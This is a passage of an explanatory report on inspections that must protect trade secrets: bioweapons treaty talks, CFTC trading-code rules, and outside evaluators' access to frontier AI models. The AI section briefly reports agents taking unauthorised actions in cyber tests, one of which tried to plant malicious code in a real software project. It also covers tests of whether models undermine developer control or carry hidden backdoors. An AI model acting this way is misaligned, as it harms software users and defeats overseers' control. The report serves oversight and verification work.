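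Officials agreed that this would protect companies better than existing technology, but they would have had to show the other two organisations how they detected fraud, and they wanted to keep those methods secret. Cybernetica estimated that a month of invoices would take ten days to process on hardware costing about €20,000, while officials processed tax returns in three days. The president accepted an amended law, and the authority went ahead with an ordinary, unencrypted system.

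The prototype's speed was probably fixable, since Bogdanov and colleagues expected to make it about ten times faster. The secrecy of the fraud tests was a more serious obstacle, and the same problem could arise in any inspection where the host might evade a test it understood. Estonia later used joint computation on real tax data, but for research. *Students and Taxes* (2016) describes a study that linked ten million tax records with education records to see whether students who worked were less likely to graduate on time.

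Agencies that look for money laundering have shown more interest, because criminals move money between banks that can't freely share customer data. Thomson Reuters' *Australia unveils world-first “privacy preserving” fintel encryption project* described a 2020 plan by AUSTRAC, Australia's financial intelligence agency, to find patterns in bank data without seeing the data. The method attaches an encrypted tag to each suspicious account. Banks pass along the tags, which they can't read, with the payments, and the agency then decrypts the tags to see which accounts the money reached.

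AUSTRAC tested this approach in a simulated network, using a sample of real data covering more than 100 million accounts (Li, Ranbaduge and Ng, 2024, *Privacy Technologies for Financial Intelligence*). iTnews' *Fintel Alliance starts planning its next-gen analytics hub* reports that the agency and its partners first used a shared analytics hub in 2024, with Australia's four largest banks. It isn't clear whether the hub uses the encrypted tags. In France, a 2022 competition produced twelve prototypes for sharing data privately (Banque de France, 2023). The International Monetary Fund was still advising supervisors in 2024 to learn the strengths and weaknesses of these technologies (Bains and Gaidosch, 2024, *Privacy Technologies & The Digital Economy*).

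Most bank supervisors have little need for these techniques because they can already read a bank's books. A total across banks would give them less information than they already have, and they would still have to find out which bank had caused a problem. Examiners also follow up on anything that looks odd, and nobody can fully specify that in advance as a computer program. Joint computation is more useful where no single authority may see all the data.

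Rival states that agreed to limit AI development would not let each other read their developers' records. They could jointly calculate how much computing power the developers had used while keeping the records secret, or have the calculation reveal only whether anyone had exceeded a limit. Each side would still have to check the other's figures. Developers could commit to their usage records beforehand, so that inspectors could open a random sample and compare it with the meters at the data centres. The states would also need a way to look for undeclared data centres.

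## Why the bioweapons protocol and the trading source code rule failed

Secure rooms, information barriers and commitments only help inspectors who have a legal right to inspect. Governments spent more than six years negotiating a right to inspect sites that could make biological weapons, and an American regulator spent more than four years considering a right to inspect the software that trades futures. Neither right came into force. In both cases, companies objected that inspectors would expose their secrets, but there were other opponents and other objections.

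### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of germ weapons. It has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation.

Two members cheated on a large scale. The Soviet Union employed more than 65,000 people at over 50 sites in a secret weapons programme, and Iraq admitted in 1995 that it had made anthrax and other agents. Both hid weapons work behind apparently commercial activity, according to *Resuscitating the Bioweapons Ban* (2004), which CSIS, a Washington research institute, produced with veterans of the American drug industry.

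Drug plants are hard to inspect for biological weapons because the equipment that grows anthrax also makes vaccines, antibiotics and yogurt. Tucker (1998), in *Strengthening the BWC*, pointed out that a few kilograms of dried anthrax could make an effective weapon, and that a 50-litre fermenter could produce a deadly arsenal within weeks. Finding a toxin doesn't prove that a plant is making weapons either, because a company making a vaccine against botulinum toxin first has to produce a large quantity of the toxin, which it inactivates late in the process. Inspectors therefore have to judge whether everything at the plant fits the product the company says it makes there.

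Records can help them do that. In Iraq, United Nations inspectors found that the government could not account for 17 tons of imported culture medium, which is used to grow bacteria. This was strong evidence of large-scale production, and the inspectors found it with the same kind of arithmetic that chemical inspectors use. But Iraq had lost a war and had to accept searches that no country would agree to in an ordinary treaty.

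In 1994 the convention's members set up a group to negotiate a protocol, a legally binding addition to the treaty. More than 50 countries took part in the talks, which began in January 1995.

### What the drug companies wanted

The Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America (PhRMA), the main American drug industry association, endorsed the treaty's goals in 1996. It also set conditions for any inspections:

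- no routine visits, only investigations of an alleged violation
- a three-quarters vote of the protocol's governing council before an investigation could start
- managed access, with the company having the final say on what was proprietary
- inspectors whom the host country found acceptable

PhRMA's voting rule would have reversed the one for chemical weapons. On a 40-member council, the chemical weapons rule requires 30 votes to stop a challenge inspection. PhRMA's rule would have required 30 votes to start one, so any 11 members could have blocked it by withholding their votes. PhRMA wanted this hurdle because a false accusation of making germ weapons could ruin a company's reputation, but the rule would also have let 11 allies of a guilty government block an inspection.

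Giving the company the final say on secrecy was also risky, because it could have kept inspectors out of any room by calling the contents proprietary. That would have defeated the inspection unless the company still had to answer the inspectors' question in another way, and the inspectors could report if it did not.

The companies did have valuable secrets. Tucker reported an estimate that the DNA sequences in the engineered microbe that produces human insulin were worth more than $1 billion. A microbe is also easier to steal than a chemical process, because a thief who left with a few living cells on a swab could grow as many more as they wanted. Model weights present much the same problem, since one stolen copy can be used to make more.

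An early visit by foreign officials had made drug companies warier of international inspections. In 1992 Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to let each other visit biological sites, mainly to check that Russia had ended the Soviet bioweapons programme. Russian officials visited a Pfizer plant in Indiana under this agreement in February 1994. The State Department coordinated the visit and handled it poorly. Pfizer had taken a risk for an agreement that was already failing, because the Russians were keeping British and American visitors out of suspicious areas at their own sites.

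The visit was no substitute for the kind of trial inspection that the American chemical industry had hosted. The government had been asking that industry for advice since 1978, but it had no such relationship with PhRMA. PhRMA's representatives met White House staff in September 1997 and urged them to settle on a position, yet officials did not consult PhRMA on the position they announced in January 1998.

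That position was a compromise between the Departments of Defense, Energy and Commerce, which wanted fewer inspections, and the National Security Council, the president's security staff, which wanted more. It ruled out random visits but accepted "clarification visits" to resolve questions about a country's declarations, and it would have let a simple majority of the protocol's council approve a challenge inspection. PhRMA still objected that hostile countries could use clarification visits for harassment or espionage.

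The industry later found some common ground with its critics. In August 2000, experts from PhRMA and the Federation of American Scientists, which supported the protocol, published *Implementing the Biological Weapons Convention Protocol in the United States* (Klotz, Chevrier and colleagues). They agreed that countries should declare relevant plants every year and accept investigations of suspected violations. They wanted American law to let a site's managers, rather than government officials, decide what to show inspectors and what to offer instead. They also wanted companies to approve declarations about their own plants and comment on proposed inspectors. But they could not agree on visits without an accusation. The scientists thought these were essential, while the industry thought they would put secrets and reputations at risk for too little benefit.

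### How secrecy weakened the draft

In November 1998 the draft protocol contained about 3,200 passages in brackets, which mark wording that negotiators have not agreed on. In spring 2001 the chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, replaced the remaining bracketed passages with compromises. His text included random visits, but a team of only four inspectors would have two days at a site and would have to give two weeks' notice.

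When the talks resumed in July, the great majority of participating countries supported Tóth's text as the basis for an agreement. On 25 July the chief American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected it, saying the United States could not support it "even with changes". According to Whitehair and Brugger, in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*, he argued that inspections could expose American trade secrets but had "almost no chance of discovering anything useful" at suspicious sites abroad. Most countries were unwilling to continue without the United States, and the negotiations collapsed.

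Mahley's two complaints were compatible. A visitor can learn something about a production method on a two-hour tour and still miss a weapons laboratory in the next building. But the United States had helped weaken the inspections. Pearson, Dando and Sims (2001) wrote in *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol* that it had often asked for weaker provisions because it worried about how they would affect it. Russia, China and Pakistan had also pressed for tighter limits on access. Each limit protected secrets but made a visit less likely to find anything, and the United States then gave that as a reason to reject the protocol.

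If the United States thought the visits too weak, it could have proposed stronger ones. Pearson and colleagues counted only 16 American working papers among more than 450, against 44 from Britain and 78 from South Africa. The count is a rough measure, since delegates also argue in meetings. But the American papers did not propose the short-notice, intrusive inspections that Mahley later called the best kind.

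Pearson and colleagues also argued that the fair comparison was with the existing convention, which provided for no visits. That argument works if weak visits do no harm, but Mahley thought they could do harm by directing the world's attention to the wrong places. A guilty government could also cite a clean report as proof of innocence.

### Three explanations for the rejection

Pressure from the drug industry certainly helped to weaken the inspections, but it explains the final US decision less well. By 2000, PhRMA had accepted declarations and challenge investigations, and it mainly still objected to visits without an accusation. If that objection had been decisive, the United States could have offered to sign a protocol without those visits. Instead, it refused to consider any amended version of the text.

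The government also had its own secret research to protect. The Defense Department and the Central Intelligence Agency were studying defences against germ weapons, and inspections might have exposed that work. In September 2001, about six weeks after the rejection, the *New York Times* reported that American researchers had developed a small bomb for dispersing biological agents. The government said the bomb was only for defensive research, but CSIS quotes a former arms control official who warned that other countries would see it as a secret violation of the treaty. Concessions to drug companies would not have solved this problem. But a government review had found 37 problems with the draft, and Mahley openly listed the protection of defence research among his objections, so it is hard to tell how much this one mattered.

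Many officials also sincerely doubted that inspections could work. A government that wanted germ weapons would probably make them at a secret site. Even after the January 1998 compromise, the Pentagon still believed that nobody could verify the treaty. Colin Powell, the secretary of state, said that the previous administration would probably have rejected the protocol too. Elisa Harris, who had coordinated that administration's policy on biological weapons, replied that it would have "embraced" the protocol.

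The doubt was reasonable, but the government did little to test it. A 1999 law required trial inspections at companies, government sites and universities, followed by a study of the benefits and risks. By 2004 neither the Clinton nor the Bush administration had carried it out. *The Chemical Weapons Convention as a Model for WMD Elimination* (Dando and Whitby, 2024) quotes a 2010 account by Mahley, who wrote that the protocol was never a priority for senior American leaders, and that government agencies had worked out why other countries' proposals would fail but had not tried to develop alternatives.

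Commercial secrecy therefore better explains why the draft was weak than why it was rejected. The government's doubts, its secret research and its leaders' lack of interest are more likely reasons it would not try to repair the text.

### A stronger inspection that industry veterans designed

The experts who worked with CSIS in 2004 agreed with Mahley that the draft's inspections were too weak. They worried that inspectors would often report that a plant could make weapons, but that they could not tell whether it did. Such a report would be useless to other governments and damaging to an honest company. Their remedy was to make inspections longer and more thorough:

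| | Draft protocol, 2001 | Industry experts' plan |
|---|---|---|
| Information declared beforehand | Extensive | Minimal |
| Notice | Two weeks | One week |
| Inspectors | 4 | 6 to 8 |
| Length of visit | Two days | About five days, or more if needed |
| First tour of the site | Two hours | At least one day |
| Samples | Only as a last resort | Final product, with others as a last resort |

Before arriving, inspectors would read the company's patents, publications and other public information to work out what a plant of its kind should look like. They would then look for anything that did not fit, such as stronger safety barriers than the product required or animals the declared work did not need. They would examine the collection of microbes, compare records from different departments and interview staff. An inconsistency might have an innocent explanation, so they would pursue it until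 they were satisfied.

Companies could black out confidential information unrelated to the treaty, and inspectors would sign secrecy agreements. The rule on samples is also sensible, because a company sells its final product anyway, so a sample of it usually gives away less than one from the middle of the process. But a sample of the final product would not reveal a weapon that the plant had made between commercial batches, so the records matter a great deal.

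The experts also had to decide which development laboratories to inspect, since the convention doesn't ban research. They chose those that grew a total of at least 10^13 cells of a dangerous microbe, about as many as a ten-litre fermenter can hold:

10^12 cells per litre × 10 litres = 10^13 cells

The limit applies to the accumulated total, so a laboratory could not avoid inspection by growing one nine-litre batch after another.

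CSIS found 16 similarities between this plan and the inspections that American drug companies already accept from the FDA. The plan's inspections would be more burdensome only in the size of the visiting team and perhaps the length of the visit. This weakens the claim that any useful inspection would be intolerable. But companies have more reason to trust FDA inspectors, whom American courts can punish for stealing secrets, and the companies need FDA approval to sell their drugs.

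The plan was to hold trial inspections at companies that volunteered, so it can't show that inspectors would catch a violator. One of the experts, William Carpenter, had represented the chemical industry in its own treaty talks. He helped design the trials even though he thought chemical weapons would be 10 to 100 times as hard to monitor as nuclear weapons, and biological weapons 100 to 1,000 times as hard.

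### The talks resume

The convention's members spent the next two decades mostly discussing voluntary national measures. The United States softened its position in 2022, when it told them they should explore "possible verification measures", as Dando and Whitby report. The members then set up a working group to strengthen the treaty, with compliance and verification among its seven topics.

The group had until December 2026 to finish its work. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) reported that its ninth session ended on 21 August with only a brief procedural report. Delegates had negotiated mostly in small private groups, and the draft of their main report was still changing. CBW Events' earlier *Some progress in clusters* (2026) had questioned whether they were making enough progress to finish on time. Even after a successful report, governments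 would still have to negotiate the inspections.

### The rule on trading software

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) oversees American markets in futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something at a set price on a later date. Computer programs place many of the orders, and mistakes in the programs can be costly. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, prices of many American shares and stock index futures plunged and recovered very quickly. In 2012 a coding error cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million.

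In December 2015 the CFTC proposed new safeguards in *Regulation Automated Trading* (2015), known as Regulation AT. Firms would have to keep all the source code they used for trading and a record of changes to it. According to the law firm Skadden's guide, *CFTC Proposes Regulation AT for Automated Trading* (2016), any representative of the CFTC or the Justice Department could inspect the code on request, without a subpoena (a formal legal order to produce evidence).

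The code may be a trading firm's most valuable possession. A competitor who read it could copy the firm's strategy, or predict its orders and profit from them. Many firms feared that hackers would steal the code from government computers. Some also argued that inspecting it without a subpoena would violate the US Constitution.

Supporters thought regulators needed the code to understand what had gone wrong in a market. Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, commented that it was impossible to reconstruct a manipulative program from market data alone (summarised in CFTC, 2016). Other commenters replied that officials would not understand the code, or that it would not explain a disruption without logs of what the program had done. The point about logs was useful because the proposal had left them out.

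The commission said that some firms had misunderstood the rule and that it had never planned to collect everyone's code in a central store. It published a revised proposal in November 2016:

| | 2015 proposal | 2016 revision |
|---|---|---|
| Who could demand the code without a subpoena? | Any representative of the CFTC or Justice Department | CFTC staff, after the commissioners had approved a "special call" |
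| What would firms keep? | Source code and a record of changes | The same, plus any logs that their trading systems produced |
| Where could officials read it? | Not specified | Possibly at the firm, or on a computer with no network connection |
| How many firms would it cover? | Thousands, according to some commenters | About 120, according to the CFTC |

These changes answered several objections, but the proposed rule did not require staff to use a secure room or a disconnected computer. The commission mentioned them only as options for officials.

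### Giancarlo's dissent

One of the three commissioners, J. Christopher Giancarlo, voted against the revision. In *Statement of Dissent by Commissioner J. Christopher Giancarlo* (2016), he stressed that the CFTC could already obtain source code with a subpoena. A firm that receives a subpoena can challenge how much it must hand over, when and how. Giancarlo argued that the code's owner would have no say in these matters under the special call. The special call would not save time either, because both procedures required a vote by the commissioners.

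Giancarlo also worried that the market oversight staff could pass the code to the enforcement staff, who would then no longer need a subpoena to get it. The proposal did not forbid this. A rule restricting how officials could use the code would have addressed this concern, much as pesticide law once restricted how the EPA could use Monsanto's data.

The fear of theft was plausible. Hackers had taken 21.5 million records from the government's personnel office, and a former employee of a bank regulator had copied thousands of files onto two portable drives that he later could not find. An attack crashed the CFTC's own servers a few hours after the news of the missing drives, but it is not known to have exposed any secrets, so it was weaker evidence than the other two cases.

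Giancarlo suggested that officials should read code only at the owner's premises or on computers without an internet connection, and return it when they finished. The two sides were close. The commission said its staff could take such precautions, and Giancarlo wanted the rule to require them. This requirement would hardly have hindered inspectors, though it would not have resolved the dispute over subpoenas.

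The revision would also have made firms that bought their trading software responsible for producing the supplier's code, which they usually could not see and which suppliers said they would not hand over. The FDA avoids this problem by letting suppliers send their secrets directly to the agency. The CFTC could have offered software suppliers a similar arrangement.

Giancarlo became head of the CFTC in January 2017, and the agency never completed the rule. In June 2020, after he had left, the commissioners voted 3–2 to withdraw it. The CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020) rejected the proposal's source code provision, its registration of more trading firms, and its detailed list of risk controls. Secrecy was one of three stated reasons, although the chairman, Heath Tarbert, called the demand for source code the most problematic part.

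The two commissioners who voted against withdrawal thought the rest of the proposal was worth saving. The CFTC instead proposed three general principles that would require futures exchanges to prevent, detect and limit disruptions. One of the dissenters, Rostin Behnam, complained that the principles were three sentences long and required nothing new of the exchanges.

### What the regulator lost

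The CFTC can still subpoena the code of a firm it suspects of manipulating a market, but it lost a way to examine code when it has no suspect. A programming mistake can disrupt trading without anyone intending to break the law, and the regulator may want to understand the mistake before it happens again at another firm. The CFTC said it typically used subpoenas for enforcement investigations and wanted the special call for this other work.

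The commission also gave up the proposed duty to preserve code, records of changes and logs for five years. This may have been the greater loss, because a subpoena can't recover a version that the firm has already deleted. The Managed Funds Association, which represents hedge funds, had objected to parts of the 2015 proposal but supported a duty to preserve source code and track changes to it. The commission could therefore have kept that duty and relied on subpoenas for access.

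When the CFTC gave up inspection without a subpoena, it could still investigate a suspected manipulator, but it lost a way to learn from accidents. The inspections might not have worked, since nobody had tested whether officials could find the cause of a disruption by reading code and logs.

### Why the chemical weapons talks went better

The chemical industry also had trade secrets, and it accepted inspectors from countries it did not trust. Its circumstances differed from those of the drug and trading firms in several ways:

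| | Chemical weapons treaty | Bioweapons protocol | Regulation AT |
|---|---|---|---|
| When did American companies become involved? | From 1978, long before the final text | Mostly from 1996, with little consultation by their government | Through public comments from 2013 and a meeting in 2016, after the first proposal |
| Were there trials? | Yes, at working plants | Not under the 1999 law, as of 2004 | No known trial |
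| What would companies lose if the plan failed? | Up to $600 million a year in exports, by their own estimate | Little | Little |
| Who else had secrets? | Armed forces | Armed forces and intelligence agencies | Software suppliers |

Early involvement probably helped the chemical industry trust the negotiators, but it can't be the whole explanation. Trading firms had several chances to comment on the CFTC's proposal, and they still opposed it after the agency changed it substantially in response. Timing may matter less than whether companies help design the inspection or only react to someone else's design.

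Trials can settle arguments that consultation can't. In the chemical trials, companies learned which secrets an inspector could discover, and governments had a chance to correct the rules. The CFTC could have asked a firm to volunteer an old version of its code for officials to examine in a secure room, and seen whether the officials could explain a past malfunction. That would have tested both the firms' fear of leaks and their claim that officials would not understand the code.

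What companies stood to lose by refusing may have been the most important difference. Chemical companies had exports to protect, but drug companies had no comparable reason to want the protocol. Some developing countries proposed free trade in biological materials and equipment among members, with restrictions only on outsiders, which might have given American exporters a reason to support the protocol. Western governments resisted because the proposal would also have ended export controls on countries they suspected of making germ weapons. Trading firms likewise could carry on as before if Regulation AT failed.

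Secrecy does not always prevent an agreement. The American armed forces also had secrets to protect during the chemical weapons talks, and managed access gave them a way to do so. Secret research on germ weapons is harder to protect this way, because covering the equipment may hide what inspectors need to see. A defensive laboratory may grow the same microbes as a weapons laboratory, and the two differ partly in what their scientists intend to do with them.

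Three cases that also differ in other ways are too few to show which condition matters most. But trials are the easiest of these conditions for a regulator to create. A government that wants to inspect AI training records could first ask a developer to volunteer the records of an old model. It could then plant a few violations in a copy and see what inspectors find and what secrets they learn.

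## What access outside inspectors of AI models have today

AI developers voluntarily give some access to outside inspectors, mostly small nonprofit organisations. Each developer negotiates its own terms and can withdraw the access. The European Union can legally demand to examine models, but it has only been able to enforce that right since August 2026. What inspectors can find depends on how much of a model they see and whether they also see the records of how the developer made it.

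### Four kinds of access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access to a model into three levels, black-box, grey-box and white-box, and treats information about the model separately.

| Access | What the inspector gets | What she could find | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers (black-box) | The model's replies, and sometimes its written reasoning | Dangerous knowledge and weak safety filters | Little beyond how the model behaves |
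| Partial view (grey-box) | The probability of each word, some internal signals, and the chance to train the model further on her own data | Rare behaviour, and abilities that ordinary questions don't bring out | Parts of the design, such as the model's size |
| Full view (white-box) | All the internal signals, and freedom to alter them | Hidden behaviour that questions miss | Enough to reconstruct parts of the model, perhaps even its weights |
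| Documents and staff | Training records, internal test results and interviews | Forbidden data, undeclared training and broken promises | Methods that a competitor could copy |

If a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries, an inspector who asks 1,000 times has only about a 10% chance of seeing it. If she can see the probability of each next word, she needs only one run to calculate how likely that answer is, by multiplying the probabilities of its words.

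The same figures can reveal part of a model's design. The model calculates its scores for every possible next word from a much shorter internal list of numbers. Someone who collects enough complete sets of scores can work out how long that list is, which indicates the model's size.

An inspector can get a full view of a model while its weights stay on the developer's servers, either through a controlled connection or by working at the developer's office. Charnock and colleagues think this would reduce the risk of theft.

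The term "white-box access" can be ambiguous, however. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a paper that Google supported, includes training data and development documents in white-box access. A developer that promises it could therefore mean access to the model alone or to the model and its records, so a contract should list what is included.

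Access to information about training data also varies. A developer might say only which topics it left out, or it might also estimate how much dangerous material got past its filters. In the fullest disclosure that Charnock and colleagues describe, the developer explains how it collected and cleaned the data and lets evaluators run controlled searches, which they need to test the developer's claims themselves.

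Deep access to the model and access to the records can't replace each other. A full view of the model might reveal a backdoor that an inspector could miss even with the whole dataset, but the inspector would struggle to tell from the model alone whether the developer had a right to use the data.

Evaluators also need time. Charnock and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests whether models deceive their developers, had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. That is enough time to run existing tests but seldom enough to design new ones.

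In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) grade audits on four levels by how much their conclusions rely on the company's word. They put the best practice of January 2026 at the lowest level. At the second level, auditors would see more confidential information and examine the whole company. At the top level, auditors could rule out significant deception, but Brundage and colleagues judged the top two levels not yet feasible. Some developers have since let evaluators work inside the company, which may come closer to the second level.

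### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that a team of six researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, had begun to receive "employee-like access". They have company laptops, office space and much the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the researchers as they would to colleagues.

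Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes. According to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), it can require redactions in narrow categories that the two sides set beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified.

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's first major report after the announcement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The work had started in August, which may be why the narrower categories did not apply. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews, and reviewed internal data on computing power and headcount, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice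 as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

For METR, the redactions were a compromise, because its staff had already seen the evidence and could publish their main conclusions, but everyone else has to trust METR. When a House of Commons committee asked about the redactions, Anthropic refused to provide the unredacted report. In a letter of 4 December, the company's head of UK and Ireland accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" (White, 2026). Anthropic could have offered to let a few vetted advisers to the committee read the unredacted report in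 a secure room.

METR has already learned things from Anthropic's private risk report that it could not have learned by questioning the models. The public version, released in August, said that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and called a higher figure plausible. After reading the private version, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models was low. But its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

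An outsider who reads both versions can also judge whether the company redacted too much. METR (2025) did this with an earlier Anthropic risk report and found the redactions justified on balance. The European Medicines Agency similarly reviews redactions in drug trial reports, but it can reject them, whereas METR can only criticise them.

Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the resident examiners at large banks, but a bank can't dismiss its examiners. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. He also points to METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. He is right about METR's authority, but the November reports are some evidence of its independence, since METR published a less reassuring judgement than Anthropic's.

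Money could also influence evaluators. METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, but it received free use of Anthropic's models. Anthropic pays another evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better.

Evaluators with this much access may also attract thieves. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the other, attackers probed METR's systems for weaknesses. METR believes the attackers accessed no sensitive information.

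### Four assessors at OpenAI

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four research organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, as its first embedded assessors. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised access like an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the pilot does not meet that promise, but welcomes it because nobody forced OpenAI to do it. Many safety researchers made the same complaint to NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

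Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot, starting in early December, in which Transluce staff can study a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can read the models' raw reasoning, selected internal tests and many transcripts of earlier training and test runs. Transluce says this access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff and decides whether to grant any further requests.

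The publication terms differ from Anthropic's:

| | METR at Anthropic, October terms | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Can the company block publication? | No | Yes, for results about internal-only models |
| What can it have redacted? | Narrow categories set beforehand | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| What can the evaluator say about the limits? | Whether it thinks a redaction is justified | Which requests OpenAI declined, and whether restrictions affected its conclusions |

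OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication. A delay is reasonable if they have found a weakness that hackers could use before the company fixes it, but it can also keep bad news from the public until after a model's release.

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is more restrictive than a redaction. A company may use its most capable model internally for months before releasing it, during which the public would learn nothing about it from Transluce. Transluce will give its complete findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so people with influence over the company will read them.

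Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project in which six people would spend four months at OpenAI examining whether models try to undermine the company's control over them during training, testing or internal use. In early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI had reduced the project to "one part of one model's training". Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* that OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation.

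If Meinke is right, a clean result under this restriction would mean little, because a model might behave well in the part of training that Apollo sees and badly in the rest. Researchers outside the pilot also warned in EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) that Apollo might be unable to reach a definitive finding. Apollo had at least insisted on the right to explain the limits of its work publicly. Without that right, outsiders might have mistaken a narrow assessment for a broad one.

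### The British institute that lost its early access

A government tester can also lose voluntary access. Anthropic declined to let the UK's AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release in September 2026, according to a *Financial Times* report summarised in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026). It was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release tests (Kelly, 2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*).

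The institute previously had extensive access. In 2025 Anthropic said that government researchers had received models at several stages of development, non-public configurations and internal security information. Anthropic changed some of its safeguards because of what they found. Testers who have to wait for a model's release can still find weaknesses, but users already have the model by then.

Weeks before the refusal, the institute reported that AI agents took 19 unauthorised actions during its cyber security tests, 17 of them involving the previous model, Mythos 5. One agent tried to plant malicious code in a real software project. There is no evidence that Anthropic withheld the next model because of this report, but an evaluator that depends on a company's goodwill may worry about publishing such results.

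Later that month the White House reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share their newest models with the institute until American officials had tested them. According to Kelly, a senior US official told *Politico* that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. Here the obstacle was the developers' own government, so a British promise of confidentiality would not have removed it.

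### What the European Union can demand

Under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents and information from developers of general-purpose AI models. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can use this second power when the documents are not enough to determine whether the developer has complied, or to investigate a serious risk across the EU. For these evaluations, it can ask for access through an online connection or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code".

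The article doesn't mention weights. Its wording seems broad enough to include a full view of the model, but a developer could argue that narrower access was appropriate.

Developers must also keep technical documentation for the Commission's AI Office. The documentation covers where the training data came from, how the developer selected it and how much computing power the training used. An inspector would need these records to check compliance with a limit on training. A developer that refuses a request for documents or access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

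Article 78 of the EU AI Act protects the developer's secrets. Officials may request only information that is strictly necessary, must protect it against hackers, and must delete it once they no longer need it. Inspectors at chemical plants work under a similar rule. The article accommodates confidentiality by restricting what officials do with a secret, but does not give the developer a right to withhold it.

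The duties on developers took effect in August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers followed on 2 August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before the duties began. It is unclear whether the Commission has used either power. Until it does, nobody will know how much access it considers necessary, or whether it has enough specialists to use that access.

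Developers can follow the EU's Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it in 2025, while Meta refused. Signatories agree to use independent external evaluators for their riskiest models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find qualified evaluators. The Code treats 20 business days as enough time for most evaluations, several times what the evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 received.

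The Code calls for "appropriate" access but does not define it precisely. It may mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues suggest that best practice corresponds to question-and-answer access with minimal information, the state of the art to a partial view with substantial information, and more innovative approaches to a full view with comprehensive information. If they are right, a developer could follow the Code without showing evaluators anything inside the model. That might be adequate for a small update, but with only that access evaluators would struggle to find hidden behaviour in a much more capable model.

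### Public summaries of training data

The AI Act also requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. The Commission's template, issued in July 2025, is meant to help copyright owners and others without revealing trade secrets. Developers list the main public datasets they used and describe the rest in general terms. For data they collected from the web, they name the top 10% of internet domains by the amount of content taken, though smaller companies can name fewer.

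A small website could easily fall outside the top 10%, even if the developer copied all of it. The template also lets developers report the amount of text in broad bands. One band runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), so a developer could add an enormous collection of forbidden text and still report the same band.

California's AB 2013, which xAI is trying to block, has applied since January 2026. It requires developers to provide a "high-level summary" that covers the sources or owners of their datasets, whether the datasets include copyrighted or personal material, and whether the developer bought or licensed them. The law has no general exception for trade secrets, which is partly why xAI sued. Besides its property claim, xAI argues that the law forces it to speak and is too vague to follow. The law was still in force in late November, while xAI's appeal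 was pending.

A summary general enough to protect trade secrets reveals little about whether the developer broke a rule. AB 2013 gives officials no special right to inspect the underlying data, so a false summary might go unnoticed unless a lawsuit or whistleblower exposed it.

European officials are better placed to check the public summary, because they can compare it with the documents they demand. A developer that left a dataset out of the summary would also have to leave it out of its technical documentation to avoid detection, and would risk a fine for misleading the Commission. The summary is weak evidence alone, but it commits the developer to a public account that an inspector can later test.

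### Source code clauses in trade agreements

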